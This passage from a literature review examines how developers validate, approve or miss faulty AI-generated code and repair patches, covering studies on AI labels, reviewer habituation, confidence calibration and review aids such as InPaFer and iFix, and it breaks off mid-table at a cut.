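A label may help people who have been asked to find and fix bugs. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java programs containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. They told half where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised where it came from.

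The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group (p = 0.04). Informed participants also reported more effort and spent more time with their eyes fixed on the screen. They may have taken the label as a warning and searched harder. But they also seem to have used Copilot more for their repairs, so some of the difference could have come from the tool.

The experiment used only faulty programs, so it can't show whether the label would also lead people to reject correct code. None of these results shows whether a label helps experts detect faults more than it helps novices.

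### Longer looks, and different ones

Eye trackers can record changes in attention that don't affect the final decision. They detect fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Long fixations suggest that someone is working hard to process what they see, and short saccades suggest line-by-line reading.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who averaged 7 years in the industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the output of an invented AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with a label and others saw it without one.

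Participants fixated on a code segment for longer when it had an AI label. The difference was negligible for short, simple code, but in one case it was about 15 seconds for 25 lines, an increase of 60%. The label made no clear difference to the length of their saccades. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly.

What participants said in the interviews also differed from what they did. Twenty said they had approached all the code the same way, but even they tended to give the labelled segments some extra attention. Many participants said they had been more thorough with labelled code, but the saccade data didn't confirm this.

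Saccade length is a limited measure of thoroughness. One reviewer can read the patch that deletes `../` character by character without thinking of an input that defeats it, while another may recognise the mistake at a glance. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who fixated longer on buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time might have been useful. They planted faults in the files but chose not to measure who found them.

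Some of the extra time may also have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either to understand the code or to check whether it matched the request. This comparison can expose a patch that ignores its instructions, but not one that follows a mistaken diagnosis in the prompt.

The label also changed what some participants looked for. A test manager with six years' experience expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and focused on code quality. A developer with two years' experience expected AI code to pass the tests and still be wrong, and checked its logic. The developer's approach is better suited to plausible patches, even though the developer had less experience. These are only two people, but they show that reviewers who are being careful with AI code can be checking for quite different things.

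Bertram and colleagues also found a shift in attention. Their students looked more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch, and more at the code when they thought a person had. Looking at the tests may help reviewers catch a plausible wrong patch if they ask which inputs the tests leave out, but not if they only confirm that the tests are sensible and pass.

The result is tentative. Bertram and colleagues report that the overall pattern of attention differed significantly between labels, with F(1, 5) = 2.149 and p below 0.05, but that value of F with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.20.

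### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In most of these experiments, people saw a handful of patches in one sitting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews spanned about seven months of 2025 and came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

The share of approvals rose from 27.9% in each reviewer's earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

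Meanwhile, the median time between the opening of a pull request and a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so the increase doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had growing queues and spent less time inspecting each change.

They call this reflexive habituation, meaning that people who repeatedly see acceptable code check less and approve almost automatically. Between the earlier and later parts of their histories, 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and 20% stayed the same.

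The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers had approved agents' pull requests less often than people's, at 30.7% against 37.8%. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, and agents' changes were about 10 points ahead. Reviewers therefore hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. (The human rate dropped again in July, to 22.2%, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews.)

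These findings fit habituation, but the drop in comments is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less (the correlation between the two changes was −0.556). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would have approved more but inspected just as closely. However, people comment mostly when they want something changed, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers studied it as carefully as before.

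The approval rate per review can also rise without reviewers accepting a larger share of pull requests, because more than half of the reviews, even among the latest ones, neither approved nor requested changes. For example, a reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has given one approval in three reviews. If the same reviewer comments only once before approving the next pull request, the rate for that pull request is one in two, although the reviewer approved both.

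### Did the reviewers change, or the pull requests?

Agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during 2025. They tried to separate this from the effect of experience by fitting a statistical model for each reviewer, using both the date and the number of reviews so far. Experience predicted approval, and the date hardly did. But the date and the review count rise together for each reviewer, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model had little chance of separating their effects.

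Approval rose clearly only for Copilot's pull requests, by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all included zero. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, the increases for Copilot, Devin and Codex were similar. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but the same pattern would appear if all three agents had improved.

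People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the people involved in agents' pull requests were often steering the agent, not independently reviewing its code. Someone who both steers an agent and reviews its code will get better submissions as they gain experience, which raises their approval rate just as habituation would. Even with a perfect statistical model, researchers couldn't use the date to distinguish this learning from habituation.

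Choosing easier jobs for agents could also explain why approval of human changes fell. Suppose that reviewers always approve 45% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones, and that people gradually hand more of the easy work to agents:

| | Easy changes | Hard changes | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, at first | 40 | 60 | 30% |
| People, at first | 60 | 40 | 35% |
| Agents, later | 80 | 20 | 40% |
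| People, later | 30 | 70 | 27.5% |

These invented figures roughly reproduce the reported pattern without any change in the reviewers. Yu and colleagues found that the typical agent pull request hadn't become smaller, but a one-line security fix can be much harder to judge than 200 lines of routine code.

Reviewers might also have good reason to look less closely. Someone who has checked many changes from an agent and found them sound should spend less time on the next routine one and save their attention for risky code. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduced effort may be rational.

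Reviewers learn poorly from experience when errors are subtle, however. If a reviewer approves the patch that deletes `../`, nothing may happen for months. The reviewer remembers the approval as a success, which makes the next one easier. Even a record with no hidden failures is weaker evidence than people may think. After 20 correct changes in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A reviewer can therefore update their trust sensibly based on what they have seen and still trust the agent too much.

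Reviewer drop-out could inflate the 14.5-point figure. Yu and colleagues say they pooled all the reviews, ordered them by their place in each reviewer's history (first, second and so on), and divided them into tenths. Taken literally, this means the last tenth contains only people with long histories, and someone with the typical 17 reviews wouldn't appear in it. If the keenest users of agents were more approving from the start, approval would rise across the tenths even if no individual reviewer became more approving.

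The comparison within each person avoids this problem and shows a smaller average rise of 6.1 points, from 30.5% to 36.6%. This is the better estimate of how much individuals changed, but it still leaves out anyone who gave up before their tenth review, which may include people who had a bad start with an agent.

### Why approval rates can't show over-acceptance

Yu and colleagues didn't know which pull requests were wrong. If q is the share of patches that are wrong, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and correct patches that reviewers reject, the approval rate is

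$$A = (1-q)(1-F) + q(1-H)$$

A study that measures only A can't recover the other three values. Suppose, for simplicity, that every review ends in approval or rejection, and that the approval rate rises from 28% to 42%, about as much as it did across the tenths. Here are four ways that could happen, with invented figures for 100 patches:

| | Wrong patches | H | F | Approved | Wrong patches approved |
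|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 90% | 45% | 28 | 6 |
| Agents improve | 29 | 90% | 45% | 42 | 3 |
| Reviewers learn to recognise good patches | 60 | 90% | 10% | 42 | 6 |
| Reviewers become less cautious | 60 | 79% | 27% | 42 | 13 |
| Reviewers skim | 60 | 70% | 40% | 42 | 18 |

The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the number of wrong patches approved halves in one and triples in the other. Only the last two rows show more over-acceptance. d′ stays at about 1.4 in the "less cautious" row and falls to about 0.8 in the "skim" row.

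To find out which row is closest to the truth, researchers could sample early and late pull requests that the same reviewers assessed, including ones they rejected. Independent experts would then judge whether each was correct, without knowing its date or the reviewer's decision. Comparing H and F over time would show whether habituation leads reviewers to accept more wrong patches, and comparing them between senior and junior reviewers would show whether experience helps prevent this.

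## Do reviewers know when they have misjudged a fix?

In the few experiments that measured confidence, programmers were usually about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These experiments don't show that novices are more overconfident than experienced developers. Most of them tested people writing code or judging assertions, so there is little direct evidence on repair patches.

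### Confidence, skill and trust

Calibration is how closely reviewers' confidence in their judgements matches how often they are right. Suppose Carla judges ten patches, says she is 80% confident about each, and is right about six. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she had said 60% each time, her calibration would have been perfect, but she would have been no better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, which is a separate ability called discrimination.

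Reviewers' confidence that they would notice a repair tool's mistakes is separate from their trust in the tool. They can distrust it and still be far too confident.

The Brier score measures how good stated probabilities are. It is the mean squared difference between the probability p that a reviewer gives of being right and the outcome o, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they weren't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

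Carla's Brier score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28. Lower is better, so she would have done better by answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists the Brier score among the standard measures for models, but it works just as well for people.

Dan also gets six patches right and is also 80% confident on average, but his confidence varies:

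| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 0.28 |
| Dan | 90% | 65% | 20 points | 0.175 |

Dan is as overconfident as Carla overall, but he is less sure about the patches he has misjudged than about those he has judged correctly, so he has some idea which patches to check again.

### Overconfidence when writing code with AI

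The best-known evidence comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Its 47 participants, 85% of them students, had up to two hours for a set of security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model. On four of the five tasks analysed, this group wrote secure answers less often than the participants without the assistant. Yet on all five, they rated their own answers more secure, on average, than the other participants rated theirs.

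In one task, which was almost the same as the file-path example, participants had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside `/safedir`. Of those with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure version, compared with 29% of those without it. The assistant's code often checked only how the path began, which doesn't stop `../`. One participant asked for the restriction, got this check and used it as their answer.

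The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than most retellings suggest. Some single-task comparisons were statistically significant, but a regression that pooled all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds estimated that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with p = 0.056. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase.

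Participants also rated their beliefs on a scale instead of giving probabilities, which rules out calculating a Brier score. They were judging code they had just written or assembled themselves. People may think better of code they have worked on than of code from a stranger, so the result may not carry over to patch review.

On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9.2% of the assistant's outputs, while those without it copied 22.4%. On the database task, the figures were 6.7% and 25.3%. There was little or no difference on the other three tasks. These results suggest that people with security experience were choosier on some tasks, but they don't show that those people knew when they were wrong.

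### Do later studies agree?

The more recent *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence but no significant effect of AI on it. The experiment recruited 44 professional developers from a freelancing site, and each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail with the user's permission.

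None of the programs that worked well enough to assess was fully secure. But across the 88 tasks, developers disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely. They gave three of those answers after using Copilot and eight after working without it. The difference was in the same direction as in the Codex experiment but wasn't significant, and an experiment with so few of these answers could easily miss a moderate effect.

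The researchers also set a demanding standard. For example, every program for the encrypted connection failed because none checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name. Since no program passed, the experiment can't show whether developers felt less sure about worse code.

Overconfidence may also depend on how clearly people understand what the code should do. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT and predict how many of 33 hidden tests their programs would pass. One group went straight to coding, while another first had to write down rules that must always hold, things the program must never do, and unusual cases.

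| | Predicted to pass | Actually passed |
|---|---|---|
| No written specification | 58% | 35% |
| Detailed specification | 43% | 66% |

(These percentages are calculated from the published averages.)

People with detailed specifications underestimated their programs about as much as people with none overestimated theirs, though Onagh and Nayebi describe this as improved calibration. Those with detailed specifications wrote better programs but were less confident in them. In patch review, underconfidence is probably the safer error, because it leads to an unnecessary check, while overconfidence can let a vulnerability through.

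The hidden tests also checked plausible rules that the task description hadn't stated. Participants who never wrote down such rules had little reason to expect failures on those tests. A reviewer with only a short bug report is in a similar position.

### Confidence in each judgement

The assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues is closer to patch review, because participants judged code they hadn't written. They rated their confidence each time, and the average was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it accurately.

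These programmers were no less confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They may also have overestimated their accuracy, which was about 61%. If 4 out of 5 on the confidence scale meant 80%, they were overconfident by almost 20 points, but this result is less firm because people may not use the scale that way.

In one case, a function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion does not remove repeats from the first list. Given `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

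Explanations could make people more confident without making them more accurate. Some assertions came with a comment that left out one of the conditions. Participants who read these incomplete comments were significantly more confident than those who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99), but they were right less often (54.3% against 62.7%). That difference in accuracy could be due to chance, though participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Coding agents usually explain their patches, so incomplete explanations could easily have the same effect in patch review.

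### How often do professionals agree about repair patches?

Researchers have seldom asked reviewers how confident they are in their judgements of repair patches. Eladawy and colleagues' students rated the patches, not their confidence in those ratings. Le, Bao and colleagues at least let people answer "I don't know" in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019).

In this study, mentioned earlier, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assessing each patch. Twenty were juniors and 15 were seniors, but the companies counted anyone with more than three years' experience as senior. The developers had an easier job than ordinary reviewers because they saw the project's own fix beside the machine's patch and had to say whether the two were equivalent.

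The five professional developers chose "I don't know" for only 5.9% of their answers. All five gave the same definite answer on 118 of the 189 patches (62.4%). Excluding "I don't know" answers, they agreed on 155. On the other 34, some said yes and others said no, so at least one developer gave a wrong definite answer on almost a fifth of the patches, even though they could see the correct fix.

The researchers later wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority's. The researchers didn't ask the majority to look again, and some of them might have changed their minds too. But the replies suggest that reviewers can easily change a definite answer when they take a second look.

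The developers' overall agreement was good by the usual standards, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). At least three of the five developers gave the same answer on 187 of the 189 patches, so a panel can produce a usable label for almost every patch even though its members often disagree.

### What if the answer key is wrong?

Few researchers can hire five professionals to label each patch, so the people who built the repair tools often label the patches themselves. Le and colleagues compared such labels with the developers' labels for the 118 patches on which all five developers agreed, and 105 (89%) matched. Of the other 13, the toolmakers had labeled six correct that the developers called wrong, and had been unable to decide about seven. They never labeled a patch wrong when all five developers called it correct.

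Automatically generated tests missed far more of the wrong patches. The researchers used two programs to write new tests and counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the project's own fix. Each program caught about a fifth of the 152 patches that the majority considered wrong, and together they caught 51, or about a third. However, the majority had also judged every patch that failed these tests to be wrong, so a patch that fails such a test is very probably wrong.

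Wrong labels can make a well-calibrated reviewer look overconfident. Suppose a reviewer says 90% and really is right 90% of the time, but one label in ten is wrong at random. The reviewer will appear to be right only 82% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Random labelling errors would make this reviewer look 8 points more overconfident than they are. But labelling errors aren't random, because labellers and reviewers tend to misjudge the same hard patches. If the wrong labels were on exactly the patches this reviewer misjudged, the reviewer would appear to be right every time. A gap of a few points between confidence and accuracy therefore means little unless the labels are very good, and some of the reviewers who look best may only share the labellers' mistakes.

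### Are novices more overconfident?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of the least competent to overestimate themselves most, and many people would expect it to make novices more overconfident. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which looks for the effect in language models, notes that psychologists still dispute whether it has a cognitive cause or is only a statistical artefact.

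Novices can appear more overconfident than experts in patch review even if nobody has any insight into their own mistakes. Suppose every reviewer always reports 80% confidence, and novices are right 55% of the time and experts 70%. Novices are then overconfident by 25 points and experts by 10, but only because novices are less accurate. To show that experts know their limits better, researchers would have to show that experts' confidence falls more than novices' when they are wrong.

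The available results don't settle even the simpler question of who is more overconfident:

| Study | Result by experience |
|---|---|
| Prather and colleagues | Struggling students often overestimated how well they had done, but the study had no experienced group |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Less experienced developers judged their programs' security less accurately, but not significantly |
| Onagh and Nayebi | More proficient Python programmers were slightly more overconfident, but not significantly |
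| Kaufman and colleagues | Experience didn't predict accuracy |

In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, the estimated effect of Python proficiency on overconfidence was +5.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to +11.4). Participants rated their own proficiency, so this may only show that people who overrated their programs also overrated their Python skills. In the assertion experiment, less experienced programmers were about as accurate as everyone else, so they could have been more overconfident only if they reported more confidence.

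It's also unclear whether AI assistance makes everyone more confident. Perry's participants, mostly students, rated their code as more secure when they had the assistant, while Mousavi's professionals showed no significant change. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and questions, so this isn't good evidence that AI assistance doesn't make professionals more confident.

### Doubt comes before the extra test

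A reviewer who feels no doubt has little reason to run another test or consult a specialist. Kaufman and colleagues saw something like this when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. The programmers decided the assertion was wrong in 29 of the 50 judgements, and in 18 of those they worked through an input that would break it. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the input to confirm it.

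People who work this way will rarely find a counterexample to a patch that looks right to them. A reviewer who is satisfied with the patch that deletes `../` once won't think to try `../../secret.txt`. In the main experiment, participants who accepted a wrong assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught it took 123. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or they may have spent it confirming one they had already noticed.

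Confidence in judging AI code isn't a reliable sign of thorough checking either. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who write code, people who reported more ways of checking AI output were no more confident in their ability to evaluate it (r = 0.05). Confidence was higher among those who had more trust in the tool (r = 0.33) or in their ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). The survey didn't test whether anyone's evaluations were right. If reviewers' confidence comes partly from trust in the tool, even those who say they require more evidence for AI-written changes may stop checking too early when they trust the tool that wrote them.

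In Mousavi and colleagues' study, only two of the 44 developers deliberately asked Copilot about security. One told it to double-check its code, and Copilot replaced a setting that would have accepted any certificate. The other asked for a security review and got several recommendations but didn't change the code, so doubt doesn't always lead to a repair.

The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' saved sessions. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings, although it added the missing server-name check in only 42% of cases. Most of the developers could have got Copilot to fix the protocol setting by asking one more question, but they did not know they needed to ask.

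Many teams tell reviewers to call a specialist if they are unsure. If "unsure" means less than 70% confident, all four of Dan's mistakes would go to the specialist and none of Carla's would.

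## What helps reviewers reject wrong fixes, and does it help novices and experts alike?

Confident reviewers rarely look for help, so an aid has to make checking nearly effortless or show them the evidence without being asked. Two tools that let people compare several candidate patches have helped them arrive at correct fixes. There is much less evidence that any aid helps someone reject a single wrong patch, and very little on whether novices and experts benefit equally.

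A good aid should help reviewers accept fewer wrong fixes without making them reject many more correct ones. Most experiments count how many bugs people fixed and how long they took, and don't directly measure either kind of error.

### Questions that filter out patches

Repair tools often produce several plausible patches for the same bug. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents InPaFer, a tool that narrows them down with yes-or-no questions. InPaFer records which method each patch changes, which lines run during the failing tests, and what values some variables take. The reviewer picks a question, such as whether a certain line should run, and the tool removes every patch that conflicts with the answer.

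In one bug from their experiment, a function that calculates the variance of part of a list added up the weights for the whole list instead of just that part. Another line in the function sets the variance to zero, which should happen only when there is a single value.

| Patch | Does the failing test now run the "set to zero" line? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up only the weights for that part | No | Yes |
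| Treat five values as if they were one | Yes | No |
| Treat any odd number of values as if they were one | Yes | No |

Answering that the line shouldn't run leaves a reviewer with only the correct patch, but a novice who mistakenly says it should run rejects that patch and keeps both wrong ones. If a reviewer answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the correct patch remains after three questions 73% of the time. At 70% accuracy, that falls to 34%.

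The tool couldn't undo a single answer, so anyone who noticed a mistake had to reset all their answers and start again. An earlier version of the paper, *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), reports that participants raised this problem. A novice who doesn't notice a mistake is worse off, because every remaining patch is consistent with their misunderstanding.

The main experiment had 30 computer science students with at least three years of programming experience. Ten students tried each bug in each condition, with 30 minutes per bug. They didn't know whether the candidates included a correct patch.

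| Bug | Candidate patches | Fixed by hand | Fixed with unfiltered patches | Fixed with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 (4 correct) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 (1 correct) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 (none correct) | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 (none correct) | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Students using InPaFer fixed 62.5% more bugs than those working by hand and took 25.3% less time. But more than half of the extra fixes were for the first of the four bugs. On the other three, students using InPaFer made 26% more fixes.

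When every patch was wrong, students using the patch-filtering tool InPaFer produced 19 correct fixes in 20 attempts, compared with 15 by hand and 13 with unfiltered patches. On bug 3, the wrong patches contained part of the right code, and one participant said they had shown which function to use. On bug 4, the patches were meaningless. Students who saw them unfiltered produced half as many correct fixes as students who saw no patches, while those with InPaFer did almost as well as students who saw none.

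Liang and colleagues don't separate people who submitted a wrong fix from those who ran out of time, so their results give only an upper limit on over-acceptance. On the two bugs with no correct patch, it was at most 1 in 20 with InPaFer and at most 7 in 20 with unfiltered patches. Everyone using InPaFer fixed the two bugs that had a correct patch, so if anyone filtered out a correct patch by mistake, they still fixed the bug in time.

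In a second experiment, 12 students and 8 company developers fixed 37 of 40 bugs with InPaFer, compared with 27 of 40 with a ranked list of suspicious lines. The researchers saw no systematic differences between people with different backgrounds, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal any because only eight developers were split between two groups and the chosen bugs didn't require specific domain knowledge. Participants in the earlier version thought that questions about which method to change would be more useful to people familiar with the project, so maintainers may gain more than these results suggest.

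### Comparing values side by side

In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared InPaFer with their own tool, iFix, which groups similar patches and shows a table of the values that variables take during the failing test. The table has one column for the buggy program and one for each patch.

In one bug, the program multiplies 1,500 by 1,500 and then by 3,001. The result is too large for an ordinary Java integer, so it wraps round to a negative number, and the program then tries to take its square root. A correct patch stores the first product as a type with a much larger range. An incorrect patch replaces that product with `n1*2*2`, which also gives a positive number and passes the tests. The table shows where the negative number appears, but the reviewer must still recognise an overflow to know which patch is right.

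Twenty students and eight professionals each tried three bugs, one with iFix, one with InPaFer and one with just the list of patches. All 28 chose a correct patch with iFix, 26 with InPaFer and 20 with the list. They took an average of 7.5 minutes with iFix, 11.1 with InPaFer and 11.8 with the list, so InPaFer saved almost no time here. The patches came from a newer repair tool and were often nearly identical, and an average of 8.5 per bug remained after people had answered all of InPaFer's questions. As repair tools improve, such questions may separate fewer patches.

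The students' times suggest that expertise affects which tool helps. In this table, calculated from the published percentages, 100 is the average time that students with two to five years of programming experience took with iFix:

| | 2–5 years | More than 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| List of patches | 148 | 95 |
| InPaFer | 103 | 123 |
| iFix | 100 | 64 |

iFix saved both groups about a third of their time. InPaFer saved the less experienced students about 30% but seems to have slowed the more experienced ones by about as much. Screen recordings showed that experienced students wanted to explore more patches, which InPaFer made awkward. With only 20 students, the reversal could be chance, and it concerns speed, not detection. Expertise couldn't affect accuracy with iFix, because nobody failed.

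Every list contained a correct patch, so the experiment can't show whether iFix helps people reject a whole set of wrong ones. With iFix, 21 participants said they felt confident about their patch, compared with seven who had used only the list. Their confidence was justified here, but the same increase would be harmful if every patch were wrong.

InPaFer and iFix also use evidence only from failing tests. If the only failing test requested `../secret.txt`, both would show the faulty file-path patch blocking the attack but would not show how it handles `../../secret.txt`.

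### Live values

Live programming displays a program's values next to the code and updates them as the programmer edits, so reviewers can try their own inputs with little effort. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi et al., 2023) tested whether it affects over- and under-reliance on AI suggestions.

In one task, three participants without live values accepted a mostly correct suggestion that had a fault. One of them never ran the code. In another task, three participants without live values struggled to inspect the program's values and didn't validate the suggestions in time, which the researchers counted as under-reliance. No participant with live values failed in either way.

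This is the only experiment here that reports both kinds of error. The display may have reduced both, but the difference wasn't significant in either task (p = 0.206, which is what an exact test gives for three failures among nine people and none among eight). The experiment compared people with and without the display, so it doesn't show whether novices or experts benefit more.

Novices might gain more if their main difficulty is tracing code by hand, since the display does that for them. But they would still have to think of an input that shows the fix is wrong.

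### Marking doubtful lines

Another approach is to mark the parts of the code that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of mark with 30 programmers from a large technology company. A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces such as a word or symbol, and gives each a probability. One kind marked tokens with a low probability, and the other marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

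In the paper's example, the code has `1` where it should have `-1`. The edit-based marks pointed to this mistake, while the probability-based marks pointed to the function's name. Many names would have been reasonable, so the model gave each a low probability, but that didn't make the chosen name wrong.

Programmers with edit-based marks finished faster and made more focused changes. Probability-based marks gave no benefit over having no marks. However, the edit-based marks nearly gave away the answers, because the researchers based them on changes that nine other programmers had made when correcting the same code with the help of tests. All the code contained errors, so the experiment couldn't test whether marks make people reject correct code.

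In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tried to locate likely faults without asking programmers first. They had language models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, until the programs passed hidden tests. They then used the internal state of a small model to estimate the probability that each line would need changing.

To judge the estimates, they used the Brier Skill Score, which compares the Brier score B with that of someone who always gives the average rate p:

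$$BSS = \frac{B_{ref} - B}{B_{ref}} \qquad\qquad B_{ref} = p(1-p)$$

If 10% of lines need changing, giving every line a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a reviewer decide where to look. Those predictions would have a Brier score of 0.09. The best skill score in the study, about 0.2, would correspond to a Brier score of 0.072.

Gros and Devanbu checked their estimates against repairs but did not test them with reviewers. They cite Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that people benefit. Their labels depend on tests, so a program that passed the hidden tests but was still wrong would be labeled as needing no changes.

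Marks could even lead reviewers to accept more wrong fixes if reviewers skim the unmarked code. Suppose reviewers find 50% of faults without marks, and with marks they find 80% of the marked faults and 20% of the others. If the marks cover 70% of faults, reviewers find 62% overall. If the marks cover only 40%, reviewers find 44%, fewer than without marks. Experts might ignore a misplaced mark more readily than novices, but neither study was designed to compare the two groups. Marks are also poorly suited to omissions, such as a fix that protects `download` but not `preview`, because the patch has no faulty line to mark.

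### Risk-based review of larger changes

Coding agents often change many files at once. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with the toolmaker JetBrains and 17 practitioners to design a way of reviewing such changes. Seven of the practitioners returned for a second workshop. In the resulting design, reviewers start with an overview, then look at the risk of each file, and then read small groups of related changes. An AI judge adds red, yellow and green lights.

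The design rates a change as riskier if it affects a file or line that has rarely changed. This would direct attention to old, stable code, but it could give a low rating to a faulty security fix in a file that changes every week.

In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort, and 52% expected to need less effort to decide how much to trust the code. They had watched an animated demonstration but had not used the tool, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. Lower effort might mean that reviewers find faults more easily, or that they stop reading once the tool indicates the code is fine, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

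Broken code was the problem practitioners raised most often in the first workshop. Heander and colleagues decided it was better dealt with while the AI was generating the code, and focused on trust, which participants had considered the most dangerous problem. Their design may still help people find faults, but nobody has tested that. They also warn against applying their conclusions to junior developers, and suggest testing whether a fixed sequence of views hinders experts.

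### Who should review which fixes?

Mostly indirect evidence favors assigning reviewers by their knowledge relevant to a particular patch rather than by seniority. Code owners are the natural choice when a fix depends on unwritten rules or on callers elsewhere in the project. Security specialists make sense for vulnerability fixes, and for ordinary fixes that affect logins, permissions or untrusted input. No experiment described here has shown that either group catches more wrong fixes than other reviewers given the same patches.

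Juniors can be useful reviewers too, as the engineer who caught the authorisation flaw showed. But someone who can't say what the code should do, or think of an input that might break it, shouldn't be the only person checking a fix. Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, reviewed 89 studies and found reports of over-reliance, particularly among novices. They found few studies of how to adapt AI tools to a developer's expertise.

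Explicitly asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities has better experimental support than any of these assignments and takes almost no effort. Hidden security tests could catch some of the vulnerabilities reviewers still miss.

Many teams require two approvals. Suppose that an owner and a specialist each reject half of the wrong patches and 20% of the correct ones, and that their decisions are independent. If both must approve, the team rejects 75% of wrong patches but also 36% of correct ones. Sensitivity (d′) rises only from 0.84 to about 1.03, so much of the improvement in catching wrong patches comes from a greater tendency to reject any patch. The team would do better if the reviewers discussed each objection and could recognise and drop the mistaken ones.

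Having a junior review first and an owner second is also untested. The junior might catch obvious faults and leave the owner more time for subtle ones, or the owner might see an approval and read less carefully. A company could test this by mixing patches it knows are correct or wrong into its review queue, then randomly choosing whether the owner sees the junior's verdict.

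## Can human review keep up as models produce more and better fixes?

People probably can't read every fix closely at the rate models now write them, and some teams have already stopped trying. Whether more wrong fixes get through depends on how many fixes there are to review and how hard the wrong ones are to spot. Adding reviewers helps a team check more fixes but may not make the wrong ones much easier to spot.

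### A smaller share of wrong fixes, but more of them

Suppose models improve and a team uses them for ten times as many fixes. Wrong fixes become rarer but subtler, so reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that reviewers accept every correct fix.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong fixes | 40 | 50 |
| Share of wrong fixes caught | 70% | 50% |
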